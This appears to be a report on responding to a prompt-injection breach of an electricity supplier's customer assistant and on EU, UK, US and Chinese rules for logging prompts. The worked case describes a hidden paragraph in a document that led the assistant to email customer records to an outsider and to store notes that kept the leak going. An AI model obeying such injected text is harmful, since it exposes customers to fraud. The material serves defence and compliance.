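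The company replaces the keys as a precaution, but the more useful repair is to let the assistant email only the address on the customer's file. ETSI requires developers and system operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. If the log did not show which key was used for each call, the company would have to replace every key that could have reached the customer database, including those of its billing software, and might interrupt services that the attack did not affect.

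### Restoring a known good state

A known good state is an earlier state of the system that the operator has reason to trust, usually because it passed its tests and predates the intrusion. NCSC and CISA ask operators to be able to restore such a state and to keep offline backups of critical resources. ETSI requires developers and system operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but only recommends that system operators make sure they can restore a known good state.

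The newest backup is often the wrong one to restore. The company backs up its assistant every night, so nine backups contain the altered guide. The parts of the assistant also change on different days, and each needs its own record:

| Part | What the company restores | Record it needs | What happens without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The version from 25 October | Conversations used in each training run | It has to distrust every version trained since 2 November |
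| System prompt and settings | The current version, which nobody has changed | Hash of the prompt sent with each request | It can't rule out a second, hidden change |
| Document index | The copy from 1 November, plus later edits that staff have checked | Who changed which document, and when | It loses nine days of edits or trusts them all |
| Stored notes | All except 23 | The conversation that produced each note | It has to delete every note written since 2 November |

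Restoring everything to 1 November would be a mistake, because the company changed its prices on 9 November and an assistant with the old document index would quote the old prices. Deleting the guide from the library might not be enough, because a search index usually holds its own copies of passages from each document and may keep returning the hidden paragraph after the file is gone.

The stored notes are harder to notice. In 23 conversations, the assistant noted that the customer's records should go to the verification team. These notes caused 19 of the 415 emails, in later conversations where the assistant never opened the guide, so removing only the guide would not stop the leak. A restart would not stop it either, because the assistant would load the notes again from a database.

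Training can also preserve the attack. Every two weeks the company fine-tunes its model on conversations that customers rated highly. The run on 8 November included 52 conversations in which the assistant had emailed the outsider, because the customers had liked its answers. The new version might have learned to send records to that address without being instructed to. These examples may have had no effect, but the company can easily go back to the previous version and remove them before the next run.

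ETSI wants developers to keep similar records for public training data. They must document where the data came from, and should note its web address and when they obtained it, so they can check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their model.

### Undoing what the assistant has done

Restoring the assistant doesn't undo what people and other systems have already done because of its outputs. The outsider has phoned some of the customers, who were expecting a call, and nine of them have paid a deposit for solar panels that don't exist. The company can warn the others and help the nine contact their banks, but it can't recall the emails.

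The assistant also marked 340 customers' files as verified, and billing staff rely on that mark when they change a customer's bank account. The company finds these files by searching the log for updates that succeeded. If the log recorded only the assistant's requests, staff would have to open each file to check whether the update had succeeded. They also need the billing system's log, because the assistant's log can't show whether billing staff later relied on a false mark.

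### Testing the repaired assistant

The company had tested the assistant with prompts every day, and the assistant passed throughout the attack. None of the prompts asked about solar panels, and the tests checked only the wording of the answers. In the new test, an invented customer asks about solar tariffs and a program checks every tool call. The emails go to a dummy server.

Engineers first run the test on the preserved copy of the compromised assistant, where it should fail. If it passed there, a pass on the repaired assistant would not show that the repair worked.

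One clean test run isn't enough to show that the fault is gone. The assistant emailed the outsider in 396 (62 per cent) of the 640 conversations in which it read the altered guide. If the guide were still in the index, a single run would produce no email 38 per cent of the time, but five runs in a row would produce none less than 1 per cent of the time (0.38⁵). Traces left by training might cause an email much less often. The company needs 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fault that appears in 5 per cent of runs.

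The company records the versions of the model, prompt, index and notes with each test result so that it can release the same combination it tested. When the tests pass, it turns the email tool back on with the new restriction and keeps the alert for unknown recipients.

### Reporting deadlines

The company has to report the breach long before it finishes these repairs. The alert at 09:40 only suggests a leak. At 13:00 an engineer opens one of the emails and finds a customer's record in it. European data protection authorities generally consider a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, so the company counts its reporting deadline from 13:00. It should log that time and its reason for choosing it, because a regulator may ask why it did not count from the alert.

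The company's other main duty to report comes from NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity that covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health. NIS2 requires them to report significant incidents, including those that can seriously disrupt a service or cause considerable damage to other people. The loss of 385 records may qualify, so the company would be prudent to send the early warning.

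| Duty | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | In this incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33, notice to the data protection authority | Controller | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours | Saturday 14 November, 13:00 |
| GDPR Article 34, notice to the people affected | Controller | A likely high risk to those people | Without undue delay | As soon as the company can identify them |
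| NIS2, early warning | Organisation covered by NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Thursday 12 November, 13:00 |
| NIS2, incident notification | Organisation covered by NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 72 hours | Saturday 14 November, 13:00 |
| NIS2, final report | Organisation covered by NIS2 | Submission of the incident notification | One month | 14 December, if it notifies on 14 November |
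| AI Act Article 73, serious incident report | Provider of a high-risk system | Awareness of the serious incident | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | Probably not due |

A company with poor logs can't wait until it has reconstructed the facts before reporting a breach. Article 33 of the GDPR lets it give approximate numbers and send further details in stages, but it has to explain any delay beyond 72 hours. If the breach happens at a processor, the processor must tell the company without undue delay.

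Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, applies to providers of high-risk systems. An assistant that answers questions about tariffs is probably not high-risk. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* notes that an AI Act report doesn't replace a GDPR notification.

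According to the guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or the most severe incidents. The first report can be incomplete. Providers must also avoid altering evidence in ways that could hamper a later evaluation, which is another reason to copy a compromised assistant before repairing it. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

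The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's code of practice for these models gives providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. It also notes that the duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market, so they may not cover an incident with an internal research model.

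### Whether the EU has changed the deadlines

Two EU amendments with similar names affect these rules, but only the one to the AI Act is law. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 is unlikely to matter much in practice before December 2027.

The other, the Digital Omnibus, is still a proposal, which the European Commission published in November 2025. It would extend the Article 33 deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require notification only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk to people. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) suggests that the higher threshold may matter more than the extra day. The reporting periods in NIS2 would stay the same.

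The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, kept both changes to Article 33. Member states agreed their position in October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own. The member states also want each country to have a national entry point for incident reports, instead of the single EU one the Commission proposed. No obligation had changed by early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), so the electricity supplier still has 72 hours. The proposal would give it until 13:00 on Sunday 15 November.

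The EU's data protection bodies support both changes to Article 33, saying they would reduce paperwork without weakening protection (*SCL's EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*). Operators with good logs would benefit most from the higher threshold. A company that could show that only names and meter readings had leaked might not have to notify the authority, while one with no record of what its assistant sent would find it much harder to argue that the risk was low.

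The risk is high under either version, because the outsider has bank details and knows which households depend on medical equipment. The company notifies the authority on 13 November and writes to the 385 customers the same day. It also has to document the breach, its effects and the repairs before it closes the case. Article 33 requires this record even for breaches that a controller doesn't have to report.

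## What do data protection rules allow an operator to log?

The electricity supplier could warn the right 385 customers because it had kept their conversations with the assistant. The GDPR required it to have a lawful reason for keeping them long before they were stolen. The GDPR accepts security as a reason for keeping personal data, but it doesn't list what an operator can log. The operator has to justify each kind of data and how long it keeps it. A log of accounts, times and model versions is fairly easy to justify, but a year of complete conversations is much harder.

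### Addresses and account numbers

The GDPR applies only to personal data. That includes a patient's account number, but not usually the total number of requests a server handles each hour.

The status of IP addresses, which identify a computer's connection to the internet, was less obvious. German federal institutions logged visits to their websites, partly to fend off attacks. The logs held the page requested, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address. Patrick Breyer, a visitor, sued to stop the institutions from keeping the address after each visit. His address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each new connection. The institutions couldn't tell whose it was, but his internet provider could.

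In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. Such means appeared to exist in Germany, because after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could get the visitor's name from the internet provider. The possibility of investigating an attack therefore helped make the address personal data.

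### Prompts, pseudonyms and EDPS v SRB

A prompt can be personal data even if it contains no name. The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises its judgment in EDPS v SRB. In that case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked a failed Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB pseudonymised some of the comments by replacing the commenters' identities with codes, then sent them to the consultancy Deloitte.

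Several authors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision. In September 2025 the CJEU set aside that judgment and sent the case back. Three of the CJEU's findings matter for a prompt log.

The CJEU held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. If a patient types "I think my doctor is ignoring my pain", the sentence is information about the patient, and also about the doctor if someone can identify them.

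The court also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If the hospital replaces each patient's account number with a random code and sends the log to a security firm that has no reasonable way to identify the patients, the log may not be personal data in the firm's hands. It remains personal data for the hospital, which can reverse the codes. Pseudonymisation helps less with prompts than with bank creditors' account numbers, because patients often type their own names, addresses and dates of birth.

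The duty to inform people depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. A hospital that plans to send patients' data to a security firm has to tell the patients, even if the firm could never identify them.

The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words. Regulators are still working out the practical consequences. In December 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, consulted 115 participants about the judgment for its unfinished guidelines on pseudonymisation, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. In July 2026, the EDPB opened a consultation on separate guidelines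 on anonymisation (Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026)).

### Who is responsible when the model is hosted elsewhere

The hospital is the controller of its chatbot's data, but the provider's role can differ between uses of the same prompt.

| What happens to the prompt | Hospital's role | Provider's role |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model answers it | Controller | Processor |
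| The provider logs it on the hospital's instructions | Controller | Processor |
| The provider trains its own models on it | Controller for passing it on | Controller for the training |
| The provider compares it with other customers' traffic to find mass copying | Controller for passing it on | Probably controller for the comparison |
| The hospital runs the model on its own servers | Controller | None |

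Comparing traffic across many customers is the least settled case. It protects the provider's own business, and the hospital neither requested nor controls it, so the provider looks like a controller. The provider could reply that the GDPR requires processors to keep their services secure, and that comparing traffic is part of doing so. If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis, and the hospital needs a reason to hand over patients' data for that purpose. The contract should address this, but it can't make the provider a processor if the provider in fact decides what the data are for.

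In its security guide, France's data protection regulator, CNIL (2024), recommends that the contract also cover how the processor returns or destroys data when the contract ends and how it reports incidents. The contract should give the controller a way to check the promised safeguards, such as an audit, and require the processor to keep logs. A hospital that signs a standard contract without reading the logging terms may find after an attack that its provider kept no logs, or that it kept everything for a year.

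### Choosing a legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is a poor choice for security logs because people must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and an attacker would do so. A contract with the user covers only the processing needed to perform it, and the chatbot can answer a question about tariffs without keeping it in a log for months.

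An operator can use legal obligation as its legal basis for logging when a law requires the log. Some operators of high-risk AI systems will be able to rely on the AI Act for this once its logging duties apply.

For most private companies, including the electricity supplier, the natural legal basis for logging is legitimate interests. Thomas Helbing's *Legitimate Interests (Article 6(1)(f) GDPR)* notes that public authorities cannot use this basis. The exclusion applies when they process data to perform their tasks. A public hospital would therefore usually rely on its public task, which must have a foundation in law. The German institutions in Breyer could invoke legitimate interests because the older directive that applied at the time did not contain this exclusion. A public hospital that cites Breyer to justify its own log is therefore relying on the wrong legal basis. It must also show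 that the logging is necessary and proportionate.

### Legitimate interests in three steps

Helbing divides the test into interest, necessity and balancing. The electricity supplier has to complete all three steps before it starts logging, and should write down its reasoning.

Showing a legitimate interest is the easy step. Recital 49 of the GDPR, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 49 Network and information security as overriding legitimate interest*, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as far as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The recital covers protection against accidents as well as attacks, so it also supports logs for finding faults. But a recital only helps to interpret the law's binding articles, and the official text has no headings and doesn't describe security as "overriding", as VeraSafe's title does. The supplier therefore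 still has to complete the other two steps.

The CJEU's judgment in Breyer supports keeping IP addresses for security, but offers little support for keeping what people type. German law, as most scholars read it, let websites use visitors' data only to provide the service and charge for it, and required them to delete the rest when the visit ended. The CJEU held that a country can't rule out storage for security in every case, because that would prevent the interests from being weighed case by case. It didn't decide whether the German websites had the right balance. In 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court, partly to establish how serious the threat of attack was. The German logs also contained search terms, which resemble prompts far more than an IP address does, but the questions before the CJEU concerned only the address.

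To judge necessity, the supplier asks whether less intrusive data would serve the same purpose. The answer differs for each part of the log, and a regulator might disagree with some of the judgements in the last column.

| Data | Security use | Less intrusive alternative | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, time and model version | Finding the people an incident affected | None that still shows whom to warn | Justified |
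| IP address | Noticing stolen passwords and linked accounts | Shortening the address after some weeks | Justified for a limited time |
| Documents read and tools called | Tracing the effects of a prompt injection | None | Justified |
| Emails the assistant sent | Finding out what each customer lost | Logging the recipient and the types of data sent | Full text justified for a short time |
| Text of flagged requests | Separating attacks from false alarms | Keeping only the suspicious passage | Usually justified, if few people can read it |
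| Text of every request | Finding attacks that no detector flagged | Keeping it for a shorter time | Difficult to justify for long |

The supplier should then weigh the benefit against the effect on customers, considering what they would expect, how sensitive the data are and which safeguards protect them. A customer would probably expect the supplier to record a login from a new country, but not expect an engineer to read an explanation of how a divorce led to unpaid bills.

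The supplier's assistant has about 2,000 conversations a day, so keeping the text for 30 days would store about 60,000 conversations, and keeping it for a year would store about 730,000. The attack through the solar guide was discovered after nine days, so the other 11 months of text would have exposed far more people's conversations to theft without helping the investigation. The supplier would have a stronger case for keeping text longer if it had some evidence that it faces slower attacks.

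Security work can protect privacy as well as harm it. Cormack (2016) argues that European law should support incident response teams because they protect users' data, and that unclear national rules make incidents harder to detect and so probably worse. Cormack also accepts that these teams can harm privacy themselves and must make sure that the benefits of their work exceed the risks.

### Using a security log for something else

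The legal basis covers only the purpose the operator collected the data for. CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a recommendation on logging, warns that using the log for anything other than securing the system may be a misuse. To reduce the risk, CNIL suggests asking people with access to the log to sign a charter of acceptable uses, and setting up an alert for any attempt by an authorised account to modify it.

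A company that fine-tunes models will likely be tempted to train on its security log, because a year of real conversations is valuable. The GDPR allows data to be used for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one, which depends on the link between the two, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for people. Training a general chatbot on security logs would probably fail this test, especially if they contain health data. Training a better injection detector on flagged requests is easier to defend because it is closer to the original purpose. The electricity supplier's fortnightly training on highly rated conversations needs its own justification and should not use the security log.

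Operators are also often tempted to use logs to appraise staff. In its 2024 guide, CNIL says that using logs to count hours worked is a misuse punishable by law. A hospital manager who used chatbot logs to rank receptionists by how quickly they answered patients would be doing something similar. But if the logs show a receptionist searching for a neighbour's appointments, investigating is part of their security purpose, which includes catching people who abuse their access. CNIL tells employers to consult staff representatives before introducing logging.

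### Minimisation and retention periods

Data minimisation means collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires, and storage limitation means keeping it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a fixed retention period for logs or prompts.

CNIL recommends keeping logs for six months to a year, which is usually long enough to identify intrusions without building up a large store that someone could attack or misuse. A controller can justify three years if its staff might abuse their access to sensitive data and it has documented procedures for checking the logs. A legal duty, a lawsuit or the analysis of an attack may also justify a longer period. CNIL doesn't accept the time limit for prosecuting an offence as a sufficient reason by itself, so a company can't keep everything for years in case a crime turns up.

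CNIL intended this range for logs that record which authorised user created, viewed, changed or deleted something, and when. It advises recording a reference to the data instead of copying them. A log of full prompts copies the data, so CNIL's advice gives little support for keeping every patient's conversation for a year.

A newer CNIL recommendation covers web filters, which are a closer case because they inspect employees' internet traffic at a gateway, much as an AI gateway inspects prompts. Mondaq reports that CNIL advises companies not to keep the content of requests unless the filter detects something malicious, and to leave traffic to banking, healthcare and public service websites encrypted. Companies can again keep log entries for six months to a year. Under this approach, the electricity supplier would keep metadata for all requests and text only for flagged ones. That policy is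 easy to defend, but the supplier would have lost most of the evidence about the solar guide, because no detector flagged the early conversations.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sets no standard retention period and expects the operator to choose and justify one. Swiss rules set a minimum of one year for the log files they require, which is CNIL's usual maximum. According to a recommendation from the Swiss regulator, EDÖB, the log files required by the Swiss ordinance must stay available in a separate system for at least that long and be used only for data protection and security.

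### The AI Act's six-month minimum

Article 19 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. Suppose the hospital runs a high-risk triage chatbot and decides it needs patients' conversations for only 30 days. It seems to have to keep them for six months under the AI Act but delete them after 30 days under data protection law.

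The hospital can usually satisfy both by handling the log entry and the conversation text separately. The AI Act requires a record of events relevant to risk, but except for remote biometric identification, it doesn't specify that the record include what people typed. The hospital could delete the conversation after 30 days and keep the model version, the triage result and the safeguard checks for six months. This is consistent with CNIL's advice, which recommends leaving personal data from the main system out of the log, or using pseudonyms, when the main data are kept for less than six months. If neither is possible, a program can automatically delete the expired data from the log.

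The conflict arises when only the text can reveal the risk. If the chatbot missed the words "tight chest", an auditor may need to see them. The hospital can then argue that it needs to keep those words for six months to comply with the AI Act. If so, storage limitation allows it to keep them for that long.

The scope of the exception in Article 19 is debatable. A broad reading would let any operator delete its log early by deciding that it no longer needed the personal data, which would greatly weaken the six-month minimum. A narrower reading, in which the exception covers specific rules and regulators' orders, seems better because the six-month duty itself affects how long it is necessary to keep the data. Neither reading allows unlimited storage after six months. An operator also cannot use the duty to justify keeping logs before the duty takes effect.

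The EDPB (2026) promised to publish joint guidelines with the European Commission on the AI Act and data protection law during 2026. In June, *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. IAPP's chart *EU digital laws* notes that logs kept for traceability may complicate people's rights to see, correct and erase their data, a problem the guidelines could usefully address.

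### Security, notice and impact assessment

The GDPR requires security that matches the risk, and a log of prompts can be as sensitive as the system it protects. CNIL recommends storing logs apart from the main system, on equipment that lets applications add entries but not overwrite old ones. It also recommends timestamping and signing entries as soon as the system creates them. People whose actions appear in the log shouldn't be able to alter it.

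The hospital has to tell users about the log. Its notice should explain why the hospital keeps prompts, on what legal basis and for how long, and who receives them. CNIL suggests giving staff this information when they log in, and a chatbot could show it before the first message. The notice needn't reveal which phrases trigger an alarm, so it gives an attacker little help.

An operator must carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, which includes handling health data on a large scale. The hospital would describe the log, explain why it needs each part, and set out the risks to patients and the measures against them. It should assess theft of the log separately from theft of medical records, because patients may tell a chatbot things they have never told a doctor. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the hospital must consult the regulator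 before it starts logging.

### Health and politics in prompts

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including data about health and data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception applies. None of the exceptions is for network security.

One exception covers providing and managing health care under a duty of professional secrecy. The hospital can reasonably argue that this includes keeping a log needed to keep its chatbot safe.

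The electricity supplier is in a worse position. A customer might write, "My son is on a ventilator, so please don't cut us off," and the supplier's log would then contain health data it never asked for. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the CJEU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data. The supplier could ask for explicit consent from customers who register medical equipment, and the exception for legal claims may cover conversations it needs as evidence. Neither exception allows it to store every prompt routinely. Removing sensitive passages before storage would reduce the problem, but filters miss some of them. Many companies are probably storing such text without an exception that clearly applies.

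A controller that processes sensitive data must satisfy Article 6 as well as Article 9. The EDPB took this position in draft guidelines on controllers that rely on legitimate interests. The *Opinion on Guidelines on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f)*, from the Turkish business association TÜSİAD, called the double requirement redundant because Article 9 already gives extra protection. The case law favours the EDPB. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that health data processed under the health care exception also need a legal basis from Article 6.

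Political data are harder to recognise. A request for help with a speech to a local party branch reveals a good deal about the user's own views, unlike a request for a summary of a party's energy policy.

An operator must still follow these rules if it tells users not to type personal details. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that providers should not shift responsibility to users through their terms and conditions. The provider of a service open to the public should assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data.

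### People who never used the system, and children

Prompts often describe other people. If a customer writes that a neighbour has been tampering with the meter, the supplier holds personal data about the neighbour, who has no account and has never seen the supplier's privacy notice. The GDPR normally requires a controller to inform people whose data it gets from someone else, but makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. To contact everyone customers mention, the supplier would first have to identify them, which would be more intrusive than leaving the text alone. The supplier can instead publish a general notice and avoid indexing its log by third parties' names.

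An operator may not know which users are children, whose rights carry particular weight in the legitimate interests test. The operator of a homework chatbot should therefore assume that many users are children, store less text and delete it sooner. Checking everyone's age would show which conversations need more protection, but it could also mean collecting identity documents from every adult.

### Requests made during an investigation

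People can ask for a copy of their data, and the operator generally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. If a customer asks the electricity supplier for all her data five days after it discovers the leak, the supplier has to give her the conversations and any risk score attached to her account. It can remove details about other people, and it doesn't have to explain how its detectors work if that would harm its security.

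A user may also want to know who has read her conversations. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people are entitled to learn when and why staff consulted their data. They can't normally learn the names of employees who were following instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights. An operator that doesn't log staff access may be unable to provide this information.

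A request from the suspected attacker is harder to handle, because the reply could reveal how much the supplier knows. The GDPR has no general exception for investigations, but it lets countries create exceptions by law. The supplier therefore has to check whether its country has one that applies.

Replacing names with codes doesn't remove the duty to answer access requests. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, the EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation preserve the right of access unless the controller shows that it can't identify the person. The supplier could match the customer to her code, so it would have to do that to answer her request.

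Requests for erasure conflict less with an investigation. The supplier can refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims or to comply with a legal obligation. If a customer affected by the leak asks for everything to be deleted, the supplier could remove her conversations from the live system, keep the copy it preserved as evidence, and block other uses of that copy. It should tell her what it has kept and why. A customer who talked only about a change of address has a stronger case for erasure, because the supplier probably doesn't need that conversation once it has ruled out a link to the attack.

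People can also object to processing based on legitimate interests. The supplier then has to stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. An active investigation would usually qualify, but a general wish to keep old logs might not.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR, could affect how the rules apply to logs. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. That might have let more companies treat coded logs as outside the GDPR. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change, and the head of the EDPS warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member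 states' October position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

The Commission also proposed an exception for "residual" sensitive data in the development and operation of AI, according to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*. This exception could cover the electricity supplier's record of the customer's remark about a ventilator, if "operation" includes security logging. White reports that the member states' version adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train models, which is a different purpose from security logging.

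The Commission's proposal could make it harder for workers to learn what their employers log. Access requests made for purposes other than data protection would become easier to refuse, and Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights. A European Trade Union Institute study, which Turki reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

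None of these proposed changes is law. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to a count by the privacy group noyb (*Ranking*). The Parliament has since paused its negotiations because its largest political group, the EPP, is divided, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv (*Digital Omnibus*). Operators should plan their logs under the current GDPR.

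### The UK, the US and China

| Place | Main justification for security logs | Minimum period for logs | Main limit on keeping prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Legitimate interests, public task or a legal duty | Six months for high-risk AI, from December 2027 at the earliest | Necessity, and the prohibition on sensitive data |
| UK | Much the same, with more explicit support for security and crime prevention | No general minimum | Much the same as in the EU |
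| US | No general legal basis required | Varies by sector and state | State privacy laws, sector rules and the company's own promises |
| China | Legal duties under cybersecurity law | Six months for network logs | Ban on unlawfully keeping inputs that can identify users |

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Recital 49, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 49 UK GDPR* reproduces. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by listing network security in the law itself as an example of a legitimate interest. It also lets private organisations process data where necessary to detect or prevent crime, without balancing that interest against people's rights in each case. Hacking is a crime, so a British electricity supplier could sometimes skip the balancing step, the third in the test, but would still have to show necessity. UK law also exempts data from the right of access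 if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice a criminal investigation.

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law. A company can generally log prompts unless a particular law prevents it, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. California requires larger businesses to disclose how long they keep personal information, and lets them refuse to delete what they reasonably need for security. Hospitals have stricter duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which also requires them to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information. The same chatbot log could therefore be regulated more closely at a hospital than at an electricity company.

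China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, so an operator without consent needs another listed ground, such as a legal duty. The Cybersecurity Law creates such a duty by requiring network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The duty covers records of network operation and security events, but doesn't clearly extend to the full text of prompts. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also tell providers not to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs and usage records that could identify a user. A provider in China therefore has to separate the logs it must keep from the conversations it may have to delete.

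## How can a log hold less personal data and still serve security?

Engineering partly determines whether the electricity supplier can protect its system with less intrusive data. A program can mask the names in a prompt, replace an account number with a code, encrypt the text with a key that expires, or keep only a summary. Each method gives customers some protection but leaves an investigator with less information.

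### Removing identifiers before storage

The most direct method is redaction, in which a program masks names, addresses and other identifiers before it writes a prompt to the log. Older programs search for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a phone number, while newer ones use a trained model that also uses context. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run, labels each token as ordinary text or as one of eight kinds of private data, such as a name, an address, an account number or a password.

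On a large set of synthetic text, OpenAI found that the filter caught 98.04 per cent of the private data, and that 94.04 per cent of what it marked really was private. Even this accuracy leaves a lot behind. If 300,000 prompts a day each contain one identifier, a filter that catches 98 per cent lets 6,000 through every day, or about 2.2 million a year. If each prompt contains five identifiers and the filter misses them independently, nearly 29,000 prompts a day keep at least one:

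300,000 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 28,800

Privacy Filter is probably less accurate on an operator's own text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of private data it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 54 per cent on specialised text. The score rose to 96 per cent after OpenAI trained the filter further on a small amount of similar text.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 varied documents. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, and large general-purpose models with access to tools reached 0.71. The score also falls when a model masks too much, so it isn't a detection rate. The study also asked 85 people what they would mask. They agreed with the benchmark 89.4 per cent of the time on data that should always be masked, but only 47.7 per cent of the time on data whose sensitivity depends on context, so no filter can match everyone's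 idea of what is private.

Language also affects how well programs find personal data. In *REDACT* (2026), a test in 25 languages, the best model had an F1 score of only 0.636, even with credit for partial matches. Rule-based programs did worst on highly sensitive data and on data that the text did not state explicitly.

A perfect filter would still leave private text in the log. The remark "My son is on a ventilator" contains nothing from Privacy Filter's eight categories, but a neighbour might recognise the family.

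Redaction can also erase evidence. The supplier's engineers found all 415 stolen emails by searching the log for the outsider's address, which Privacy Filter might well have masked. They found the conversations that used the altered solar guide by searching for its hash. OpenAI (2026) warns in the filter's model card that it sometimes mistakes hashes for passwords. The supplier should run the filter only on free text and protect addresses and account numbers in other ways.

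An organisation that filters personal data out of its logs also has to decide where to put the filter. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that prompts reach application logs and the traces in monitoring tools as well as the model provider. A filter in front of only one of these leaves copies of the data in the others. Filtering before the model reads the prompt would cover them all, but then a chatbot couldn't use a patient's date of birth to find their appointment.

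### Keyed pseudonyms

Replacing an identifier with a consistent code, instead of leaving it blank, at least lets an investigator see that two entries concern the same person. If the code is a plain hash, it is easy to reverse when there are few possible inputs. An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of IP address, has 32 bits, so only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, exist. A thief with a log of hashed addresses can hash every possible address and look for matches. At a billion hashes a second, which a good graphics card can exceed, this takes about four seconds. Hashing the supplier's 200,000 customer numbers would take far less time.

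A keyed hash adds a secret:

pseudonym = H(key, address)

Without the key, the thief can't compute the pseudonym of any address, and a random 256-bit key is far too long to guess. The supplier can still compute the pseudonym of a suspicious address and search the log for it.

If the key never changes, a customer keeps the same pseudonym for years. A thief who knows that a neighbour contacted the supplier at 09:14 on a certain day can find the entry for that time, read the pseudonym, and use it to find all the neighbour's other entries. If the key changes every day, the thief can link only the entries from that day.

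Daily keys also prevent the investigator from linking records across days. The supplier's intruder first logged in four days before replacing the solar guide. With daily keys, the intruder's address would have had a different pseudonym each day, so nobody reading the log would have seen that the visits came from the same address. The supplier would also have counted a customer whose record leaked on two days as two victims.

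The supplier can reduce this loss by keeping old keys in a separate store for, say, 90 days. An investigator who has a suspect's address can then compute 90 pseudonyms and search for each. This works less well when there is no suspect yet, because the investigator must convert every entry back to a common code to look for unknown users who return, which removes the protection from everyone in that period.

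Daily pseudonyms make slow attacks harder to detect, because the detector has to start again each day. Khilar's formula gave about nine weeks to detect a faint copying campaign. A program that briefly holds both days' keys could move each account's running total from the old pseudonym to the new one. It should round the totals first, because a distinctive number that appears under both pseudonyms would link them.

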